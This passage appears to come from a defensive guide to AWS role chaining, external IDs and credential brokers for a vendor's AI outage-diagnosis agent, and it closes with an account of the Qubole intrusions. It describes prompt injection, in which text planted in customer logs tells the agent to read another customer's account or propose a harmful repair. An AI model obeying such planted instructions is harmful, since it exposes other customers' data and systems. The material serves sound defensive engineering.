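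A thief could do the same after stealing the execution role's credentials, perhaps through a flaw like those Mascellino reported in AgentCore's development kit. Reaching a diagnosis role takes three AssumeRole calls, so reaching all 40 takes 120. At the pace of the AI attacker in AWS's decoy, a thief could access every customer's logs in about 16 minutes, and a simple script would probably be much faster.

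The vendor could write code in the agent's program that chooses the customer, so that the model can't. This would stop some mistakes, but any code running beside the agent may be able to read the execution role's credentials and call AWS without going through that step.

A better solution is a credential broker, which obtains credentials for the agent one task at a time. The broker is ordinary software that the model cannot reach. When an employee of customer 17 signs in and reports an outage, the vendor's system opens task 4821. The system takes the customer's identity from the login, never from anything the model writes, and gives the agent a token for that task.

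When the agent needs to read logs, it sends the broker the token. The broker looks up the task, finds that it concerns customer 17 and allows diagnosis, and assumes the roles in the chain, starting from a role of its own. It gives the agent only the final `AgentDiagnosis` credentials and withholds those for `customer-17` and `AgentEntry`. An instruction to open customer 23's account now fails because the agent cannot specify a customer in its request.

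The 40 customer roles must trust the broker's role and no longer trust `agent-role-diagnosis`, or the agent could bypass the broker. The token must be hard to guess and work only for the agent session that received it. If tokens were plain task numbers, a misled agent could try the numbers of other customers' open tasks. The broker should also check that a task is still open before it renews credentials.

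The broker can also make AWS requests possible without ever giving the agent credentials. Aembit, which sells such software, says it checks that a program is authorised, obtains temporary credentials from STS and inserts them into the program's request to AWS. The agent can't reveal credentials it never holds, but it can still misuse any requests the broker allows. The drawback is that every call then depends on the broker.

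AgentCore's Gateway can do part of the broker's job. AWS explains that each gateway runs under its own execution role, separate from the agent's. This moves the permissions away from the agent's code, but it doesn't determine which customer's account the agent reaches. If the gateway's role can enter all 40 accounts and the agent can pass any customer number to a tool, the agent can still reach every account.

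A broker's role can still reach every customer. But an attacker has a harder time influencing the broker than an agent, because the broker doesn't read logs, run a model or execute code that a model has written. It accepts a token and looks up a record, a job small enough for the vendor to review thoroughly. The broker should run in a different account from the agents that talk to the public, and very few engineers should be able to change it.

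### Approval before the repair role

The agent can usually use the diagnosis role without approval, because reading logs doesn't change the customer's systems. A person should approve repairs before the agent receives any `AgentRepair` credentials, since the role's permissions allow harmful restarts as well as sensible ones.

In the example, the agent finds that a new release caused customer 17's outage and asks to roll it back. The broker sends this request to an engineer at customer 17, along with the release number, the servers involved and the evidence. If the engineer approves, the broker uses `AgentEntry` to assume `AgentRepair`. It can add a session policy that allows only this rollback, so that the approval doesn't also grant the repair role's other permissions.

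The agent must not hold the `AgentEntry` credentials, since it could use them to assume `AgentRepair` without asking. The engineer also needs to see some of the original log lines, because an attacker who can put text into the logs may be able to make the agent propose a harmful repair and explain it convincingly.

This approval exists only in the vendor's software. AWS doesn't enforce it, so an attacker who took over the broker could skip it. A customer that wants stronger protection needs an approval step inside its own account.

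AWS launched temporary delegation in November 2025. AWS (2025) describes it as a way for customers to give a product vendor limited access for deployments, upgrades or occasional maintenance without creating a permanent role. According to AWS, the customer sees the requested permissions and the length of access in the AWS console. If the customer approves, the vendor receives a token that it can exchange for temporary credentials, and the access ends automatically. Customer 17 could then do without a permanent repair role, so an attacker would have no such role to assume between outages.

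Only vendors that belong to AWS's ISV Accelerate programme and have a product on AWS Marketplace with a "Deployed on AWS" badge can offer this. AWS describes the process mainly as a way to set up a product. Repairs count as maintenance, but a repair needed at three in the morning would have to wait until someone at customer 17 was awake to approve it in the console.

A company that runs its own agent can take ideas from TEAM, an AWS tool that gives employees temporary extra access. According to AWS, TEAM uses group membership to decide who can request access and who can approve it. TEAM is for people who sign in through the company's login system, so the company would have to build the agent's side itself. It is still worth separating requests from approvals, so that the agent can request a repair but never approve one.

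Multi-factor authentication, in which a person enters a code from a physical device or an app, is a poor fit here. AssumeRole supports it, and a trust policy can require it, but AWS ties the device to the user who makes the call, and here the caller is software running under a role. The code would also show only that somebody had the device, not which repair they had agreed to.

### AWS's pattern for software vendors

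*How to improve cross-account access for SaaS applications accessing customer accounts* describes AWS's version of this design. In its example, a vendor's product has separate components for analysing computing, storage and logs, and all the components use permanent keys from the customer.

AWS replaces those keys with a role in the customer's account and an external ID that is unique to each customer. A single role for the whole product tends to collect permissions for every component, so AWS recommends a separate customer role for each one. A component's role in the vendor's account (Role A) assumes a shared integration role (Role B), which assumes the matching role in the customer's account (Role C). Customers only have to trust Role B, however many components the vendor adds. But their logs show only Role B, so customers need other information to tell which component was acting.

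Role B's trust policy has to list every component, but AWS limits the length of these policies. AWS therefore suggests tagging each component's role and letting Role B trust any role with that tag. The vendor can also restrict Role B to customer roles with a particular tag. Tags keep the policies short, but anyone who can tag roles in the vendor's account can grant access to Role B.

AWS's design separates the vendor's components from one another more than it separates the customers. Role B can access every customer's account, so someone who stole a Role B session could try all of them. The external IDs would hinder the thief only if the thief didn't have them. If the vendor splits Role B into 40 roles, one for each customer, a stolen `customer-17` session opens only customer 17's account, and the vendor can cut off one customer by deleting one role.

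The extra separation is worth having for an agent that reads text written by strangers, but it won't help against an attacker who takes over the broker, because the broker can assume all 40 roles. A vendor that already uses AWS's pattern would therefore gain more by adding a broker than by splitting Role B.

### What the chain costs and when to shorten it

Every link adds a call to STS before the agent can start work. Three extra calls make little difference to an investigation that takes several minutes, but they add up if the agent goes through the whole chain each time it uses a tool. The broker can avoid this by keeping one session for each task and reusing it until it is about to expire.

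The number of roles is a bigger burden. Counting the execution role, the full chain needs 161 roles for 40 customers, while direct assumption needs 81. Each has a trust policy and a permissions policy. CloudSLAW uses an AWS tool to create identical roles in many accounts from one template, and the vendor could give its customers a similar one. A template reduces typing, but a mistake in it would affect all 40 customers.

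Failures are also harder to trace. When the agent can't reach `AgentDiagnosis`, the cause could be a missing permission or an incorrect trust policy at any of three links, and neither company can see all the policies. Trend Micro's *Prevent IAM Role Chaining* recommends finding and removing role chains because they complicate permissions and troubleshooting. That is too strict for a vendor that needs access to customers' accounts, but it is a fair reason to remove links that serve no purpose.

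AWS re:Post similarly recommends adding the second role's permissions to the first, instead of chaining them, when both roles are in the same account. This makes sense when the same program always needs both sets of permissions. It would be a mistake for customer 17, because `AgentEntry` would then have the permissions of both the diagnosis and repair roles, and every routine investigation would start with permission to restart servers.

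AWS DevOps Agent, AWS's own product for investigating outages, uses a shorter chain. According to AWS, the agent's role in a company's primary account directly assumes a role in each of the other accounts. AWS recommends giving the agent only read permissions. An entry role is less necessary when one company owns all the accounts and the agent can't make changes.

A company can shorten the work further by collecting its logs in one place. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi Account Enterprise Environments* recommends connecting the account where a company archives its logs, so that the agent can trace calls across the whole organisation without a role in every account. But this gives one read-only role access to every account's activity. The vendor shouldn't combine its 40 customers' logs this way, because an agent misled in a single session could then reveal all of them.

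Direct assumption can also allow longer sessions if the caller doesn't start with a role. Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* describes both options for a service that runs infrastructure changes. When Spacelift's servers assume the customer's role, they are chaining, so the session lasts at most an hour, but it can last up to 12 hours if the worker machine running the job assumes the role itself.

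Sandboxes for agents are starting to offer similar access. E2B's *Workload identity*, a feature in private beta, gives code in a sandbox short-lived identity tokens that it can exchange with STS for temporary credentials. The software that creates the sandbox defines the tokens at the start, so it is a natural place to fix the customer and role for a task. But the agent has little need for 12-hour sessions. The three-hour job needs only three renewals, and the broker and the customer get another chance to stop it at each one.

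The vendor could remove `AgentEntry` from its chain with little loss of security if the diagnosis and repair roles each had their own trust policy for the vendor and the broker still enforced approval. Customers may prefer to keep it because it gives them one place to check the vendor's external ID and block new sessions.

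## Using external IDs against the confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, which customer 17's external ID is there to prevent, is older than cloud computing.

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

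The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special licence, and couldn't specify which one it was using. Hardy didn't think it should have checked the file name, because some users had good reasons to write to other directories and a list of forbidden files would need changing whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two sources, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

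A role's ARN works like the file name in this story. It identifies a role but grants no authority. The vendor's software supplies the authority, which 40 customers have given it.

### How one customer could open another's account

Suppose the vendor uses one role for all its customers, and customer 17's trust policy lists the vendor's account but doesn't require an external ID. Customer 23 could then get into customer 17's account:

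1. Customer 17 gives the vendor the ARN of its `AgentEntry` role.
2. Customer 23 enters the same ARN on the vendor's website, as if the role were its own.
3. Customer 23 reports an outage. The vendor's software looks up customer 23's record and finds customer 17's ARN.
4. The software calls AssumeRole. AWS allows the call, because the vendor has permission to make it and customer 17 trusts the vendor.
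5. The agent reads customer 17's logs and sends its findings to customer 23.

Customer 23 hasn't stolen any credentials. A credential broker wouldn't stop the attack, because it would correctly identify customer 23 and then use the ARN in that customer's record.

The ARN is easy to find because it consists mainly of an account number and a role name, and vendors often tell every customer to use the same role name. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* (2020) notes that account numbers and role names often appear in documentation, code repositories and screenshots. Someone who has only the account number can guess role names with Pacu, a tool for testing attacks on AWS, and the failed guesses are logged in the attacker's account, not the victim's.

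Now suppose customer 17's trust policy requires `c17-8f2e0b7a`. The vendor's software always sends the ID of the customer that made the request:

| Who made the request | Role in that customer's record | External ID the vendor sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 17 | Customer 17's `AgentEntry` | `c17-8f2e0b7a` | AWS allows the call |
| Customer 23 | Customer 17's `AgentEntry` | `c23-41d9a6e3` | AWS refuses the call |

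Customer 23 can still enter any ARN, but it can't change the external ID that the vendor sends for it. Bean's *How to Use External ID When Granting Access to Your AWS Resources* describes the ID as a way for the caller to specify whom it is acting for. The ID does roughly what Tymshare's extra system call did.

The chain in the example has a second barrier, because a request from customer 23 starts from `customer-23`, which customer 17 doesn't trust. The request would fail even with the right external ID. The vendor should still require external IDs because some customers will trust the vendor's whole account, and a vendor with one shared integration role may have no other way to prevent requests for one customer from reaching another's account.

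### Generating, binding and testing the ID

The vendor has to generate the external ID. Dileepan and McDowell explain in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others* that a customer who can choose an ID can enter another customer's ID and the matching ARN. The vendor also needs to make sure that no two customers have the same ID, which it can't do if they choose their own.

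AWS recommends a separate random ID for each AWS account, so a customer that connects three accounts gets three IDs. According to Praetorian, one of the main reasons vendors let customers edit the ID is that companies with 50 or more accounts want to use the same one everywhere. If they do, somebody who learns the ID from a poorly protected test account could try it on the account with the company's most sensitive data. The IDs in the example are short to make them readable. A real one should be a full universally unique identifier (UUID), a random value that nobody could realistically guess.

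Next, the vendor stores the ID with the customer's record on its server. The website can display the ID so that the customer can copy it into a trust policy, but the server should never accept an ID back from the browser. Making the field read-only isn't enough, because anyone can alter the request the browser sends. The vendor can offer a button that generates a new ID for customers who need one.

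The vendor should then test the role before saving its ARN:

```
def register_role(customer, role_arn):
    own_id = load_external_id(customer)

    if can_assume(role_arn, external_id=None):
        reject("The role accepts calls without an external ID")
    if can_assume(role_arn, external_id=random_uuid()):
        reject("The role accepts the wrong external ID")
    if not can_assume(role_arn, external_id=own_id):
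        reject("The role refuses the correct external ID")

    save_role(customer, role_arn)
```

The first test finds trust policies that have no external ID condition or that check the ID only when the caller sends one. The second finds policies with a wildcard, which require an ID but accept any value. A role that doesn't exist would pass both tests, so the third confirms that the role works. The third test also stops customer 23 from registering customer 17's role, because that role doesn't accept customer 23's ID.

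A customer may loosen its policy later, perhaps while trying to fix a broken connection. Datadog's *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024) therefore suggests repeating the check on a schedule.

The first test also protects the vendor's own accounts. AWS Organizations gives each company a management account, which can enter the company's other accounts through a standard administrator role, `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`. That role doesn't require an external ID. If the vendor ran its integration software in the management account, a customer could register the administrator role of one of the vendor's other accounts, and the vendor's software would assume it. Datadog advises against running any software in the management account, but its *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 14% of organisations ran virtual servers there, up from 9% a year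 earlier.

Some vendors also refuse to let two customers register the same AWS account. Datadog calls this the most efficient protection against confused deputy attacks, where the product allows it. Praetorian found that it often blocked the attack but could be bypassed. For example, when a trial ends, the vendor may free the account number for someone else to register while the old role is still in the customer's account. The rule is therefore better used alongside external IDs than in place of them.

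Customers also need clear instructions for setting up external IDs. In *Cursor AWS Sts:AssumeRole not working for cloud agents*, gdemesa describes trying to give Cursor's coding agent access to an AWS role. Cursor generates an external ID for each team, but gdemesa had put the numerical team ID in the trust policy instead, so AWS refused the agent's call. The check worked as intended, but Cursor's documentation hadn't made it clear that a team administrator had to obtain the external ID. A frustrated customer might have deleted the condition to make the connection work.

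### Whether the ID is a secret

AWS says it does not treat the external ID as a secret. Anyone with permission to view a role can read its external ID, whereas AWS hides a password or secret key after creating it. CloudTrail also records the ID in plain text.

An external ID resembles a password in that both sides have it and the caller must present it, but it works only for callers that the trust policy already accepts. Suppose customer 23 finds customer 17's ID in a screenshot. If customer 23 calls AWS from its own account, the call fails because customer 17's trust policy doesn't accept that account. If customer 23 goes through the vendor, the vendor sends customer 23's ID instead, so that call fails too.

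This answer depends on the vendor's software working correctly. If the vendor lets customers type in an ID, the ID becomes a badly protected password. None of the vendor websites that Praetorian examined limited the number of guesses on the page for connecting an account. Praetorian wants vendors to treat the ID like a private key by keeping it out of logs and hiding it once the connection works. It also asked AWS to stop logging the ID in plain text.

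AWS's advice is a little inconsistent. On the same page, AWS says that the external ID isn't meant to be a secret, but also that only the customer and the vendor should know it and that it shouldn't be guessable. AWS also accepts an existing customer number as the ID in one place on that page and recommends a random string in another.

Datadog accepts that the ID needn't be secret, but it keeps its customers' IDs in a secrets store, separate from their account numbers and role names. That seems the best compromise, because it takes little effort and an attacker who steals the vendor's role still has to find the IDs. However, the vendor can't control who reads the ID in a customer's account, so its design should remain safe even if someone published all 40 IDs.

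### How often vendors get it wrong

The best-known evidence is a survey published on 12 June 2020 by Praetorian, a security company, which tested 90 vendors that reached customers' AWS accounts through roles. It found that 37% had implemented the external ID incorrectly, for example by letting customers edit it. Another 15% displayed a fixed ID on the website, but their servers accepted a different one if the tester altered the request. In total, 52% of the vendors, or about 47, had one of these flaws.

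When the testers could change an ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to see whether another safeguard would stop the attack. The vendors ranged from startups to billion-dollar companies, and most sold cloud security. Praetorian came across many of them while working for its clients, so they weren't a random sample of the market. It tried to contact every vulnerable vendor, and some have presumably fixed the problem since.

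The survey is more than six years old, and later evidence measures something different. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined the roles that its customers had created for outside vendors and found that 2% didn't require an external ID. The average organisation had 10.2 vendor roles, so there was about one unprotected role for every five organisations. This is encouraging, but it shows only that customers usually add the condition. Datadog would count a role as protected even if the vendor let any customer enter that role's external ID. The 2026 edition has no figure for external IDs.

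Large companies have continued to make this kind of mistake. In February 2024, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, instructors at the security training company SANS, reported a confused deputy flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which checks the security of customers' cloud accounts. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and Hartman writes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that under certain conditions it could reveal one customer's security findings to outsiders.

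Defender runs on Microsoft's cloud and was checking accounts on AWS. Software outside AWS often presents a signed token instead of AWS credentials, using a call named AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity, which doesn't support external IDs. Evans's *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* recommends checking another value that identifies the customer, such as the session name or a field in the token. In Evans's deliberately insecure demonstration, the vendor names each session after the signed-in user, so a trust policy that accepts only the session name `cdim_alice` shuts out a user named Eve. A vendor that moves its agents to signed SPIFFE tokens would need a similar check.

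Praetorian also questioned whether roles were better than permanent keys. It argued that a vendor that mishandles external IDs has in effect turned the ARN and the ID into a key, and that customers may not realise they need to replace it after a breach. The point about breaches is fair, but permanent keys also go unreplaced for years. Datadog found that the share of AWS users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The vendor would do better to fix its external IDs than to go back to storing keys.

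### When the deputy is an AI agent

In the attack by customer 23, ordinary software used the wrong ARN. An AI agent can become a confused deputy even if every customer's record is correct. Hartman argues that, because of prompt injection, this results from how agents work rather than from a configuration error.

Hardy's compiler had separate code for its statistics and for the user's debugging output. A language model, however, receives the vendor's instructions and a stranger's log entry in the same stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. The model therefore can't be trusted to decide which customer it is working for.

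The vendor could give its agent either of these tools for reading logs:

```
read_logs(role_arn, external_id, start_time, end_time)
read_logs(start_time, end_time)
```

With the first tool, the model fills in all four values. Suppose an attacker writes an instruction in customer 17's logs to compare that customer's system with customer 23's, and includes customer 23's role ARN and external ID. If the agent complies, it sends the right ID for customer 23's role, so the ID gives no protection. The vendor's separate `customer-23` role would help only if the agent couldn't use it.

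With the second tool, the model chooses only the times. As with the credential broker, the vendor's software identifies the customer from the authenticated request and looks up the role name and external ID. Neither value should come from a prompt, a log, a support ticket or anything the model writes. The model doesn't need to see the external ID, so the ID should not appear in the agent's instructions or tool results.

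An agent that can edit customer records can also cause the same confusion indirectly. A misled support agent might replace customer 23's ARN with customer 17's. Customer 17's trust policy would still reject customer 23's external ID, unless the agent could also edit the ID. Changes to either value should go through the registration tests, and no agent should be able to skip them.

AgentCore needs similar care with users. Software that starts an agent there can attach a user ID so that the agent acts for that person. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* tells companies to take the ID from the authenticated login, not from a value the client supplies, because one user could otherwise impersonate another. AgentCore also doesn't check that a session belongs to the user trying to continue it. If the vendor's software didn't check either, an employee of customer 23 could continue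 customer 17's session and ask about its logs. The external ID wouldn't prevent this, because the vendor's software would have sent the correct one when the session began.

### What the external ID can't stop

The external ID separates customers from one another, but it doesn't prevent misuse inside the right customer's account. If the agent obeys an instruction planted in customer 17's logs while diagnosing customer 17's outage, the check still passes because the vendor has sent the correct ID for that customer.

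The external ID check does not protect customer 17 from someone who steals an employee's login to the vendor's website. The vendor's software treats that person's requests as customer 17's and sends customer 17's ID. Evans points out that the check is also meaningless if an attacker takes over the vendor's platform, because the attacker can then send any ID the platform holds.

An attacker who only partly breaks into the vendor may still be able to enter its customers' accounts. Praetorian notes that the vendor's CloudTrail logs contain the ARNs and external IDs of all its customers. An attacker who can read those logs and use the vendor's role needs nothing else. The vendor should restrict access to these logs as strictly as access to its database of IDs.

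AWS checks the ID only when the vendor calls AssumeRole, so a thief who steals the resulting credentials doesn't need it.

### AWS services as deputies

AWS's own services can also be confused deputies. For example, CloudTrail can store one account's logs in another account's storage bucket if the bucket's owner trusts CloudTrail's service principal, the identity CloudTrail uses for its requests. But any AWS customer can use CloudTrail. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains that a stranger who knows the bucket's name could set up CloudTrail in another account and have it write logs to the same bucket.

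When an AWS service makes such a request, the usual solution is to check which customer it is acting for, rather than to use an external ID. AWS can attach this information to the request, and a policy can check the account with the condition `aws:SourceAccount` and the particular resource with `aws:SourceArn`. The owner of the bucket can therefore accept logs only from its own account, or only from one CloudTrail configuration. Because AWS supplies these values, the customer doesn't have to rely on a vendor to send the right one. Not every service supports them, so the service's documentation is worth checking first.

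AWS's own outage agent, AWS DevOps Agent, uses both conditions. Suppose customer 17 decides to use it alongside the vendor's agent. Customer 17 creates an agent space, which defines the accounts and tools that the agent can use, and a role that the service can assume. AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability* gives a trust policy for this role, which in customer 17's account would contain:

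```
"Principal": { "Service": "aidevops.amazonaws.com" },
"Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "222222222222" },
  "ArnLike": {
    "aws:SourceArn":
      "arn:aws:aidevops:eu-west-1:222222222222:agentspace/*"
  }
}
```

Without the conditions, the policy would let the service assume the role no matter which customer it was working for. A stranger could try to create an agent space in their own account, enter the ARN of customer 17's role and ask about customer 17's outages. The conditions make AWS block this because the request's source account is the stranger's.

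The asterisk lets every agent space in customer 17's account and region use the role. If the company has one space for its shop and another for its payroll system, either space could use a role meant for the other. Plerion's *Bedrock'n'role* found the same weakness in the roles AWS creates automatically for Bedrock agents, where a wildcard lets any agent in the account use them. Customer 17 can limit the role to one agent space by replacing the asterisk with that space's ID. AWS already does this for the role that the product's web application uses.

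For a role in a second account, the conditions must identify the first account, where the agent space is, not the account that contains the role. For example, Classmethod's *AWS DevOps Agentのマルチアカウント構成をTerraformでデプロイしてみた* uses the first account's number and the exact ARN of its agent space.

The vendor should protect its agent's execution role in the same way. If the agent runs on AgentCore, the trust policy for `agent-role-diagnosis` should accept AgentCore's service principal only when the request comes from the vendor's account and, once the agent exists, from that agent.

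These conditions keep out other accounts, but they don't stop an employee from using a service to gain extra permissions within the company's own account. To prevent this, AWS requires anyone who connects a role to AWS DevOps Agent to have the `iam:PassRole` permission. The same requirement applies to the product's optional second role, which is for making changes, much like the repair role in the example.

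*Confused Deputy Flaws Let Low-Level Users Hijack Azure and Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Config Connector, a Google tool for managing cloud resources, accepted an organisation ID from a user and acted on it with its own powerful credentials, without checking that the user had any rights in that organisation. A user with no Google Cloud permissions could become the owner of a whole organisation. Google described this as "working as intended", and the flaw was still open in July 2026. AWS AppSync also had a confused deputy flaw, which Datadog's researchers reported on 1 September 2022 and AWS fixed five days later (Paganini, *Experts found a vulnerability in AWS AppSync*, 2022).

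Like external IDs, the source conditions don't help when the intended agent reads text planted by an attacker. AWS tells users of DevOps Agent to connect only data sources they trust and to restrict who can write to them. That is difficult for a web shop, since any visitor can add text to its logs.

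## Writing the trust policy in each account

An external ID stops one customer from using the vendor to reach another, but it does little against someone who has stolen the vendor's own credentials. For protection against that thief, customer 17 depends mostly on the rest of its trust policy. This is the whole policy for its `AgentEntry` role:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
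      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {
        "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/customer-17"
      },
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "c17-8f2e0b7a" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` is the date of AWS's policy language, not of this policy. `Statement` holds the rules, and this policy has only one. `Effect` makes the rule allow the call instead of denying it, `Principal` lists who may assume the role, and `Action` is the call they may make. `Condition` adds requirements the call must meet. The policy has no `Resource` line because the resource is the role itself, as AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* explains.

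A request must meet every condition in an `Allow` statement to match it, but matching one such statement is enough to grant access. If an engineer adds a second, looser statement to fix a broken connection, requests that meet it are allowed even if they fail the strict one. A `Deny` statement overrides every `Allow`, so it suits rules that should have no exceptions.

### Trusting one role or the vendor's whole account

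Many vendors ask customers to put this in the `Principal` line instead:

```
"Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:root" }
```

The "root" principal covers every user and role in the vendor's account, not only the root user. AWS describes this as delegating authority to the account, so the vendor's administrators choose which of their identities can use the role.

Suppose the vendor's account contains a user created years ago for a monitoring script, with permission to assume any role anywhere. A thief with that user's key and the external ID can enter customer 17's account if customer 17 trusts the whole vendor account, but not if it trusts only the `customer-17` role. The thief would first have to assume that role, and its trust policy accepts only the credential broker. An administrator of the vendor's account could change that policy, so trusting only one role doesn't protect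 customer 17 if the thief has taken over the whole vendor account.

Listing a role can also break the connection if the vendor later recreates that role. When customer 17 saves the policy, AWS replaces the role's ARN with a unique internal ID, although the console still displays the ARN. If the vendor deletes `customer-17` and creates a new role with the same name, the new role has a different ID, and AWS refuses its calls until customer 17 saves the policy again. This protects the customer from someone who deletes the trusted role and replaces it with their own, but a vendor that rebuilds all 40 roles has to ask 40 customers to edit a policy.

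A condition on `aws:PrincipalArn` avoids the edits. Customer 17 would list the whole account as the principal and require the caller's role ARN to match `customer-17`. AWS doesn't convert ARNs in conditions to internal IDs, so the policy would keep working after the vendor rebuilds the role, but it would also accept a replacement role made by an attacker. Listing the role directly as the principal is better here, since the vendor can normally update its roles without deleting them.

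The `Principal` line can also contain a lone asterisk, which accepts callers from any AWS account. Callers still need permission in their own accounts, but an attacker can grant themselves that permission. The policy's conditions would be the only protection, and AWS strongly advises against using the asterisk this way.

### Adding conditions one at a time

Requiring the external ID guards against a confused deputy, but it also prevents anyone from assuming the role through the AWS console, which can't send the ID. A support engineer at the vendor may ask for an exception so they can use the console. Adding a second `Allow` statement that doesn't require the ID would allow this, but it would also let the vendor's software assume the role without the ID.

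An organisation condition checks `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, the ID of the AWS organisation that the caller's account belongs to. Requiring customer 17's organisation ID on `AgentEntry` would lock out the vendor. The condition belongs on `AgentDiagnosis` and `AgentRepair`, which only `AgentEntry` should assume. A `Deny` statement there for everyone outside the organisation would have blocked the leftover test access to `AgentRepair` described earlier. AWS's version of this statement exempts AWS services, because a role meant for one of them would otherwise stop working.

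Customer 17 could require the vendor's organisation ID on `AgentEntry`, but this adds little when the policy already lists a single role in that organisation. The condition is more useful to a company that runs its own agents and wants to accept callers from any of its accounts.

A network condition limits where the call can come from. If the vendor's broker always uses addresses in 203.0.113.0/24, customer 17 can require that range with `aws:SourceIp`. A thief who copies the vendor's credentials to another machine then can't assume the role from there. The condition fails if the vendor moves its broker to new addresses without warning. It also fails if the broker reaches STS through a private connection inside AWS, because those requests have no public address to compare.

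The check applies only to the AssumeRole call. AWS notes that it doesn't limit where the resulting credentials work, so someone who steals the `AgentDiagnosis` session from the agent can still use it elsewhere. Preventing this requires a similar condition in the role's permissions policy or an organisation-wide policy. If the broker and the agent run on different networks, customer 17 needs both sets of addresses.

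Customer 17 can also use `sts:RoleSessionName` to require a session name that starts with `outage-`. This catches calls from software that shouldn't be using the role and makes the logs easier to search, but it can break tools that generate their own session names. It is weak against an attacker, because the caller chooses the name and anyone who has seen the vendor's logs can copy the format.

A source identity is a label that stays fixed through later links of the chain. The broker could set it to `task-4821` when it assumes `customer-17`, and customer 17 could refuse sessions without a label of that form. A thief can't change the label on a stolen session, but can start a new chain with any label after stealing the broker's credentials.

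Source identities are also the easiest of these conditions to get wrong. Every role in the chain must allow `sts:SetSourceIdentity` in its trust policy, and AWS warns that a labelled session can't assume a role that doesn't allow it. So each customer would have to update `AgentEntry`, `AgentDiagnosis` and `AgentRepair` before the vendor started labelling that customer's sessions.

Policies can check tags on the caller too, but customer 17 has no control over who sets tags in the vendor's account.

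With the network and session name added, the condition in the `AgentEntry` policy becomes:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "c17-8f2e0b7a" },
  "IpAddress": { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24" },
  "StringLike": { "sts:RoleSessionName": "outage-*" }
}
```

### The Qubole intrusions of October 2026

Qubole is a data-processing platform that works inside its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer creates a role that trusts Qubole's account, and Qubole uses that role to manage computing and read stored data. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker with stolen Qubole credentials used these roles to take data from one customer after another.

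*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, gives the most detailed account. On 14 October, somebody using Mullvad, a VPN that hides a user's IP address, began assuming customers' roles with the credentials of an IAM user in Qubole's account. In the affected environments, Wiz saw only the attacker's activity from that IAM user. From 15 October, most of the activity came from a server rented from the hosting company OVH.

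On 18 October, the attacker started using a second IAM user from the same account. Qubole's platform also used this IAM user, and its legitimate requests came from AWS infrastructure. The same day, calls from another Mullvad address assumed roles at several victims in quick succession. Every AssumeRole request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the attacker included an external ID and succeeded.

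In most of the environments Wiz examined, the attacker's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. Many organisations had stopped using Qubole but left the trust policy in place, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026).

The data security company Sentra discovered the campaign in its customers' accounts and reported it to Wiz, which investigated with Sentra and Mandiant, Google's incident response company. According to Sentra's *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026), the attacker first tested the credentials on one low-value role, looked around and stole thousands of customer-profile files. Within minutes of moving on from this test, the attacker had entered every role that trusted Qubole and started bulk downloads, which ran in the background for days. Finally, the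 attacker stole backups of production databases.

Each role took about a second to assume, so a thief could enter the accounts of all 40 customers in the example in under a minute, before anybody at the vendor had read the first alert.

Inside each account, the attacker listed storage, databases, servers, roles and encryption keys, then looked for more credentials. Sentra counted about 100 passwords and keys that the attacker read in seven minutes from Secrets Manager, Parameter Store (another AWS service that holds settings and secrets) and the settings of Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request). The stolen secrets included Qubole's own tokens and external IDs, which some customers had stored there.

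The attacker tested some of the stolen secrets with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for checking leaked secrets. They included AWS keys and credentials for Microsoft Entra ID and Okta, two services that manage company logins, so the theft could have spread well beyond AWS. Wiz saw the attacker download whatever each role could read, sometimes whole storage buckets in one session. Sentra found no sign that the attacker changed or deleted anything, and the lack of changes made the theft harder to notice.

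The number of victims is uncertain. Sentra reports "more than a dozen organizations" in one place and dozens of Qubole customers in another. Arghire (2026) uses the lower figure in *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*, and Wiz gives none.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got the credentials. AWS says its services worked as designed, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *TruffleHog-Linked Hackers Exploit Trusted AWS Access to Breach Cloud Environments*. That is true, since the customers' policies allowed all of these calls.

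Wiz also found a smaller campaign, from 8 to 11 October, that used permanent AWS keys that customers had created for Qubole. It compromised a few environments, so using keys instead of roles did not protect customers. Le Monde Informatique reports no definite link between the two campaigns.

### Which lines would have stopped the attacker

Suppose each victim had used customer 17's policy, with Qubole's details in place of the vendor's:

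| Line in the policy | Would it have refused the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Qubole's whole account as principal | No, because both stolen users belonged to it |
| One Qubole role as principal | Yes for direct calls, but not if the stolen users could assume that role |
| The external ID | No, because the attacker had the right ones |
| Qubole's organisation | No, because the calls came from Qubole's own account |
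| Qubole's network addresses | Yes, unless the attacker could also send calls from Qubole's systems |
| A required session name | Yes at first, but the attacker could have copied the format |
| A required source identity | Yes at first, for the same reason |

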